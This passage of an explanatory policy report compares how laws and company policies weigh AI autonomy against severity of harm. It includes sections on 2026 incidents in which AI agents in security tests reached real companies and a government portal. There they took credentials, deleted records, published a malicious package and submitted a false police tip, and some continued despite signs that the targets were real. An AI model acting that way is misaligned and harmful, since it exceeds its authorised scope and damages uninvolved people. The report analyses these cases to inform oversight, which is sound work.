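| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Building disguised backdoors to steal software keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

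The monitoring agents have one of the highest autonomy scores and almost the lowest possible risk score. The agents that retrieve medical records mostly do what someone has just asked them to, but a mistake could expose private information.

Few clusters score high on both dimensions. The backdoor cluster is the clearest example in the table of one that does, but it may well consist of security tests, since Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample are evaluations.

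Risky actions of any kind were uncommon in the sample, so the rarity of these clusters doesn't show that companies withhold autonomy from their most dangerous agents. For example, if 5% of actions were high-risk and 20% were highly autonomous, only 1% of actions would be both, even if companies ignored risk when they granted autonomy.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The true figure for human involvement is probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls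 on highly complex ones.

### What experienced users do instead of approving

Claude Code users who switch to automatic approval as they gain experience may still be paying attention. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

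That interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of the catch rate. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed.

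Programming is also unusually easy to supervise in this way. A developer can run the code and test it before release, whereas checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so the scores depend on Claude's judgement. Anthropic recommends using them only to compare actions, and even those comparisons can be puzzling. One cluster of agents stealing credentials under the guise of legitimate development scored 3.3 for risk, far below the 6.0 for the similar-sounding backdoor cluster. The lower-scoring cluster's description mentions "red team" work (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), which may be why Claude rated it less risky. But Claude couldn't reliably tell tests from real use, or tell whether the cryptocurrency trades ever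 went through.

Claude also scored each call in isolation, so it could miss dangerous combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it to a stranger. Averaging the scores within each cluster can hide a few very dangerous actions among many harmless ones. Anthropic excluded clusters that too few customers used, so the sample could leave out a rare but dangerous deployment.

Long jobs with hundreds of small steps count for more than short ones, which probably helps explain why software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. The study also covers only one provider's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic expects agents at the extremes of both dimensions to become more common as they spread into higher-stakes fields.

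Later data from Anthropic cover about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These data come from a single programming product, so they can't establish how autonomy and severity are related in hospitals or banks.

### Little within reach

An autonomous system can be harmless because it has no access to anything valuable. The monitoring agent reads status messages and raises alarms, so the worst it can do directly is raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. If the company also lets it restart servers, it is no more autonomous than before, but a mistake could now take a website offline.

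Restricting what an agent can reach limits the damage it can do, however it behaves, just as a low account balance limits the damage a payments agent can do. This holds as long as the list of what the agent can reach is correct and stays correct.

### More reliable than the person it replaces

The other reason is that a system may make fewer mistakes than the person who used to do the job. Removing human review lets more of the system's errors through, but a company replacing a person also needs to compare the system's errors with that person's. If the system makes one-fifth as many errors, all equally bad, it is as safe without a checker as the person would be with one who stops 80% of errors.

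Driverless taxis are probably the best-documented case. They operate at SAE level 4, with nobody at the wheel to catch a mistake that can kill. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for the taxi operator Waymo, published a study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver up to the end of January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road.

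Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers, although that estimate is based on very few crashes. The evidence is stronger for collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where crashes with any reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, also show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

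The study provides little evidence about deaths, because road deaths in the United States occur roughly once every 80 million miles, and even a fleet of average human drivers might well have had none in the 56.7 million miles studied. The results cover only one company's cars in a few cities, mostly on ordinary streets, so they give little information about a rival's software or snowy mountain roads, and they don't apply to driver-assistance systems.

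Cars that run identical software are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistakes as each other. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, another operator. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, because any of them might have done the same. A good average safety record is therefore most informative about situations the cars have already encountered many times.

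A driverless taxi is safe because it is unlikely to make an error, though an error could still do severe harm. A new city or a software update could make errors more likely without changing what the car can hit. The monitoring agent, by contrast, can become unsafe if someone connects it to something valuable, because its safety depends on its errors doing little damage.

### Security tests that reached real companies

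In 2026 several AI developers discovered that agents they had tested in supposedly closed environments had acted on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found, and a fuller account in September added a fourth. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises.

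A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, although everyone involved assumed it was offline and the instructions to Claude said so. The instructions set no limits on which systems Claude could search. In each run, a single copy of the model did roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without human involvement.

| Model | What it reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|
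| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | It took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public repository for most Python software | It published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used one security company's credentials to enter its database |
| An internal research model | Unrelated organisations' systems, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It broke in, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
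| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | It broke in after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most damaging of the first three because the model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. The malicious package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. It affected a security company that had no connection to the exercise and that Claude had not known existed.

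These outcomes were very rare. Anthropic initially found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar problem prompted it to search its records. The earliest of these dated from April. The fourth, from January, went unnoticed until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't detected anything either.

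### Was the open connection or the model at fault?

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it seemed to believe this. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

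Part of the evidence for the new interpretation comes from reruns, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given individual outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

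The research model decided to stop its attack, but it continued in most cases when researchers reran its transcript. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may not apply to real systems.

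Both explanations can be right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that the models should have behaved well enough to prevent the harm when isolation failed. In its July report, it also acknowledges that people made a mistake in assessing the tests. A low-risk rating for an environment full of fictional companies is valid only while the agent stays inside, where nothing is real.

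Anthropic had also run the models without their usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure what they could do and assumed they could do no harm in a sealed environment. When the isolation failed, an agent instructed to attack was online without the filters a released model would have had. According to Anthropic, those filters would have blocked the first three incidents.

Suppose developers test the unsupervised payments agent on a copy of the banking system by giving it 50 fraudulent invoices from past cases, each for €200,000. It pays half of them, which is useful to know and costs nothing. But if there is a 1% chance that someone has connected the test to a real, well-funded account, the expected loss is 1% of €5 million, or €50,000. That is five times the expected loss from a month of real use in the earlier example, because the test deliberately provokes errors.

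Isolation can fail even without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's July report describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an agent can find such flaws, a test environment does not set a fixed limit on severity, just as a payment cap does not if the agent can remove it.

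### Agents with deliberate access to the internet

In other tests, internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, but it could also reach the real internet, which was standard in the institute's security testing at the time. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

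That is 21% of runs, compared with about 0.004% in Anthropic's first review. The two figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the connection.

Attacking computers is an unusual job for an agent, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four security incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. But milder failures have occurred during routine browsing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data or submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents.

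One incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to claim that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

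The developers had apparently assumed that this list covered the actions that mattered. But the instructions treated submitting a form the same way whether it contained a newsletter subscription or false evidence in a murder case. The tip went to spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. A more convincing tip that named somebody could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

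### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government portal also began with an ordinary request. An internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

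A request to research spending looks harmless because anyone can do it with published figures, and the task did not require permission to enter a government server. But the internet connection put that server within reach, and the agent was capable of getting in. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

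The agent retrieved some non-public data, read parts of the service's internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in, so the direct damage seems to have been minor. But an agent that can create a file on a server might be able to do more harm there, which makes the actual damage a poor measure of the risk.

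The response was slow at every stage. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "obviously unacceptable". If the agent had altered the statistics instead of leaving a test file, officials could have relied on false figures for nearly three months before anyone warned them.

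## Laws and company policies that use one dimension, either or both

A rule can base extra oversight only on how severe the harm could be or only on how autonomous the system is. It can also use both dimensions, and require extra oversight either when both are high or when at least one is. All four types of rule exist, although most rules mix them to some extent.

### Canada: impact decides the human role

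Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions that have a greater impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that departments use in administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a permit or a benefit. Departments rate each system from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to Level IV, for those with very high impact and often irreversible effects. In the 2023 text, decisions at Levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement", but at Levels III and IV the "final decision must be made by a human".

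The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, a proposal from November 2024, kept this division and added that people can override the system at every level. The government updated the directive in 2025. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with impact.

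A department can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers is in scope, while a spam filter isn't. The program that scored Dutch childcare benefit claims would therefore have been in scope if a Canadian department had used it. But the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays Canada's child benefit, is exempt because of the law that created it.

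It is also unclear how much the directive would have helped the Dutch parents. Levels III and IV require a human to make the final decision, and Dutch officials already did. The duty to give people a meaningful explanation when they lose a benefit might have helped more, since even the officials had no explanation of the scores.

The impact level can understate severity because it also depends on other factors. The assessment tool has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, including 60 for questions about the decision and its impact and 55 for questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information. A system with every possible point for decision and impact but none for anything else would score 36%, which is only Level II. That combination is unlikely, because grave decisions about people nearly always involve personal data.

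Safeguards can also lower the level. A system with 95 points scores 56%, which is Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for consultation and other precautions, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. This lowers the score to 48%, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision, even though a wrong decision would do just as much harm.

A rule like this can miss small harms that add up, because a Level I system may make a million decisions without direct human involvement. The tool's guidance partly addresses this by suggesting more frequent reassessment of high-volume systems. The rule can also be needlessly strict, since an officer has to make a Level III decision even if the software makes fewer mistakes than officers do.

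### The EU AI Act: severity first, then autonomy

Most of the demanding duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its intended use falls in one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. The classification doesn't depend on autonomy, so software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

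A system's influence over the decision has a limited effect on its classification. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the eight areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only preparatory work. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Once a system is classified as high-risk, autonomy helps determine how people must oversee it. Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. An autonomous system might need a reliable way to stop it, while one that only gives advice might need an interface that helps people notice bad advice. The Article doesn't define levels of autonomy or say how much oversight each one needs.

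The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that lawmakers postponed them in June 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act's risk classes can miss systems that are both autonomous and capable of expensive mistakes. The payments agent that sends €200,000 without approval would probably not count as high-risk, because paying a company's suppliers isn't one of the listed uses. This gap is partly deliberate, since the Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means a company can't rely on the Act's "high-risk" class in place of its own assessment of severity.

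Agents are also hard to classify because their uses are hard to predict. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that an agent with a significant real-world impact could fall outside the main duties if its provider describes its intended use narrowly. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would limit this by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

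The 2026 amendment also transfers the provider's duties to a company that changes the intended purpose of someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must help with documentation and testing unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way.

*Regulating AI Agents* also criticizes the Act more broadly for treating an AI system as a fixed product whose risks remain fairly stable after release. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The paper treats the losses as trivial but the implications for governance as serious. The small losses are also a good reason not to impose high-risk duties on an AI system that runs a vending machine. The criticism is more persuasive for an agent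 that could move from restocking drinks to screening job applicants without a change to its software, because its severity class would then depend on its current task.

### Weapons: autonomy first

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, bases its strictest review on autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank doesn't.

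Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean a decision made well before the weapon picks a target. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, however destructive they are. A large missile that an operator aims at a specific building is exempt, while a small armed drone that finds its own targets usually isn't. Both still need rigorous testing and legal review.

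Some autonomous weapons are also exempt. One exemption covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as a device that jams electronics. Others cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. An incoming salvo may leave the operator no time to approve each attack. These exemptions reduce the burden on autonomous systems that are less likely to kill people by mistake or that must react quickly.

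The directive has no provision that adds senior review for semi-autonomous weapons when the stakes are especially high. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so targeting software such as Maven would probably fall outside it. Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon system, that system would normally be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, because a person selects the targets. A strike such as the one on the school in Minab can therefore happen without the weapon or the software having needed that review.

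The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

### Liability that follows control

Autonomy could also determine who is liable for harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. At levels 1 and 2, the user would bear most of the liability. Responsibility would begin to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers and providers would bear more of it at level 5.

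The brief's model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the system. Under a 2018 act, an insurer compensates victims quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The reasoning is that whoever controls the car can best prevent a crash.

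Severity still matters under a liability rule, even if autonomy alone decides who pays, because compensation rises with the harm. A developer liable for a level 5 agent has more reason to prevent a €200,000 mistake than a €20 one. Compensation only works as an incentive if victims can prove the harm and the developer can afford to pay.

The main weakness is that, when the system is an adviser, a rule that makes the user liable whenever the user decides would give the developer little reason to present advice in a safer format. The developer chooses that format, and it affected how often Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists repeated the system's mistakes. A developer might also add an approval step that it expects users to click through, because that would lower the agent's level. The scheme in Interface is intended to encourage useful approval steps, and courts would need to distinguish those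 from steps that users are expected to click through.

### Article 22 of the GDPR: both conditions required

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The first condition concerns autonomy and the second severity, and both must hold. An automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

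Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are fully automated and significantly affect someone, so it doesn't burden most harmless automation. A spam filter, for example, works without human review but rarely affects anyone significantly. However, a system can do great harm and still fall outside Article 22 because a person makes the final decision. Other data protection duties still apply to that system, but Article 22's special rights do not.

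A company can exploit the gap by adding a token human reviewer. Suppose a lender's software rejects 10,000 loan applications a year, and the lender hires a clerk who spends five seconds confirming each rejection, about 14 hours a year in total. If the clerk's confirmation counted as a human decision, the system would be classed as less autonomous and the applicants would lose their rights under Article 22. The catch rate would still be zero, because the lender would reject the same people.

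Regulators therefore look at what the human reviewer actually does. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, human review must be "more than a token gesture", according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology office. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the UK regulator's guidance as requiring a reviewer with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can override it. Dutch guidance from July 2025, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, also calls for reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

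*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example of sufficient human involvement. A recruiter reads every candidate's score, profile and responses, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to reject. The ICO adds that the recruiter must do this for all candidates, not just those with high scores. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the rejections of the other 950 may still be solely automated.

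The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Employers who don't realise this might also fail to offer the safeguards that the law requires.

AI agents may make the test harder to apply. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* predicts that reviewers will struggle to independently oversee an agent's whole decision process. If an agent decides which records to retrieve, which to ignore and how to summarise them, a reviewer who reads only the summary may have full authority to reject the agent's recommendation but no way to notice what it left out.

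### The SCHUFA ruling and the UK's reform

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, calculated their score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

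Otherwise, the person could have been left without a remedy. The bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to justify it.

The ruling focuses less on who formally decides and more on how much the advice determines the outcome, which is closer to measuring how many errors people catch. If a lender follows a score in almost every case, there is very little room for correction, whether or not someone at the bank signs the letter. But "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A lender that followed scores 99% of the time would be an easy case, but one that followed them 70% of the time would be much harder to judge, especially since lenders should often follow good advice.

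The UK has since relaxed its restrictions. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in broader circumstances, except where they involve special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The safeguards still apply only when a decision is both significant and made without meaningful human involvement.

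The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review a solely automated decision and possibly change it. A lender that makes decisions without human involvement must therefore offer human intervention, but these rules don't require it of a lender whose decisions involve a careful reviewer.

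The reform gives companies less reason to use token reviewers to get around restrictions, because they can now automate more decisions openly. Some incentive remains, since a company that can show meaningful human involvement still avoids the safeguards.

### California's law on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by severity. The developer's model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

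- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk must always meet the minimum severity, but autonomy is only one way to meet the other condition. A chatbot that only answers questions can therefore pose a catastrophic risk if it helps someone build a weapon. Article 22 would never apply to that chatbot's advice, because the person using it makes the decisions.

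The definition also has gaps. A criminal could direct an AI model through every step of a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The criminal's direction arguably counts as human supervision, so the attack might not meet the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. The definition requires a single incident, so it may also exclude harm spread across many conversations. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, the total would exceed 50 but no single incident would.

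Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report certain incidents to the state. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic's security tests that reached real companies would probably not have qualified on that ground, because the known damage was to data and computer systems.

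Because its floor is high, SB 53 imposes little needless work on ordinary software. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models has a comparable list. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that providers that follow the voluntary code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The list covers how even a non-autonomous model might help someone make a weapon, and it covers loss of control even when nobody misuses the model.

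### Company policies: from separate triggers to combined ones

Early safety policies at AI companies treated misuse and autonomy as separate reasons for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set stricter security and deployment standards for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse "OR that show low-level autonomous capabilities". In December 2023, OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework that rated models in four categories, including model autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, and OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

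These policies measured what a model could do alone, not how independently it acted in a particular deployment. The model's capability is a reasonable substitute because a company that releases a model to thousands of customers can't know which of them will remove approval steps. But it gives little information about any single deployment.

Separate triggers are useful because the threats are different. For example, Anthropic didn't need evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerously autonomous to apply its weapons safeguards to the model. The disadvantage is that an autonomy trigger can apply to models with no obvious way to do serious harm, which became more likely as models learned to work for hours on ordinary programming tasks.

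Anthropic and OpenAI both later moved away from autonomy as a general trigger. Anthropic's October 2024 policy made general autonomy a checkpoint for further testing and tied its formal threshold to the automation of AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework replaced the autonomy category with one for AI self-improvement and listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research. These revisions focus on particular harms that autonomy might make possible.

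One threshold in Anthropic's policy of February 2026 concerns opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. It covers models that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. Access partly determines how much damage a model could do, so this threshold requires something like severity as well as autonomy. Weapons remain a separate trigger. The company also dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, so the consequences of crossing a threshold are less certain than they were in 2023.

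### "And" triggers compared with "or" triggers

In the payments example, it makes a large difference whether a rule joins the two dimensions with "and" or "or". The table shows which versions of the agent would get extra oversight under each kind of rule.

| Trigger | Unsupervised sorter | Sorting adviser | Payment adviser | Unsupervised payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
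| High autonomy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| High severity **and** high autonomy | No | No | No | Yes |
| High severity **or** high autonomy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The "and" rule leaves out the payment adviser, which is nearly as harmful as the unsupervised payer if the clerk is inattentive. The "or" rule covers both, but also the sorter. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, checking one of the sorter's filings saves 80 cents on average, while checking a large payment saves €160. If extra oversight means reviewing every action, the "or" rule wastes a lot of effort on the sorter.

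Assessment errors also affect the two rules differently. Suppose assessors rate each dimension correctly 80% of the time, and their errors on the two are independent. An "and" rule would then flag only 64% of systems that are high on both, while an "or" rule would flag 96%. But the "or" rule would also flag 36% of systems that are low on both, compared with 4% for the "and" rule.

Companies can avoid an "and" rule by changing whichever condition is cheaper to change. This is usually autonomy, as with the lender's 14 hours of confirmations, because reducing severity may mean giving up the loans or payments. Under an "or" rule, adding a clerk to a high-stakes system doesn't avoid oversight, because severity alone triggers it.

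An "or" rule therefore makes most sense when the duty it triggers is light, such as recording what a system does or testing it before release. An "and" rule suits burdensome duties, such as human approval of every action, provided regulators check whether the reviewers catch errors.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* applies a version of the "and" rule to individual actions. It recommends human confirmation when an agent sends, publishes, spends or otherwise changes something, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". The exemption requires both conditions, so the agent still needs confirmation if either is uncertain. The guide also recommends that departments plan for reviewer fatigue, which can turn confirmation into the token approval that undermines Article 22.

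## Two-way tables in safety engineering

An "and" or "or" rule treats each dimension as either high or low. A two-way table can grade both, so a system with moderate severity and moderate autonomy gets moderate scrutiny. One such table is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment usually called MIL-STD-882E.

### Why software has its own table

For most hazards, MIL-STD-882E combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Under its example figures, a fatal accident with a 1 in 500 probability is a high risk, and one with a probability below 1 in a million is a medium risk. Engineers can often estimate these probabilities for a valve or a pump, because thousands of similar ones have failure records. A program written for one missile has no such record. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software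 function "difficult at best" to determine, so for software, the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware.

Severity has four categories, and a hazard belongs to a category if it could meet any one of the criteria.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
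| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The degree of control has five categories:

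- **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware, and there is no planned way to detect a problem and safely intervene before an accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. In both cases, several independent backups protect against each hazard.
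- **Influential:** the software supplies information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

Together, the two ratings give a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
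|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires no safety work once a safety engineer has confirmed that it applies. At index 4, engineers only have to run tests aimed at safety. At index 3, these tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

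A project can skip some of this work, but the omission counts as a risk. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the project must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Incomplete tasks for index 4 count as a low risk.

### How the table weighs severity against control

Influential software that could contribute to a death gets index 3, the same as autonomous software that could do only marginal harm. High severity can therefore compensate for low autonomy, and the reverse, but not equally. Autonomous software with negligible potential for harm gets index 4, which means less scrutiny, so severity alone leads to more scrutiny than autonomy alone. This seems right given how much damage some advisory systems have done.

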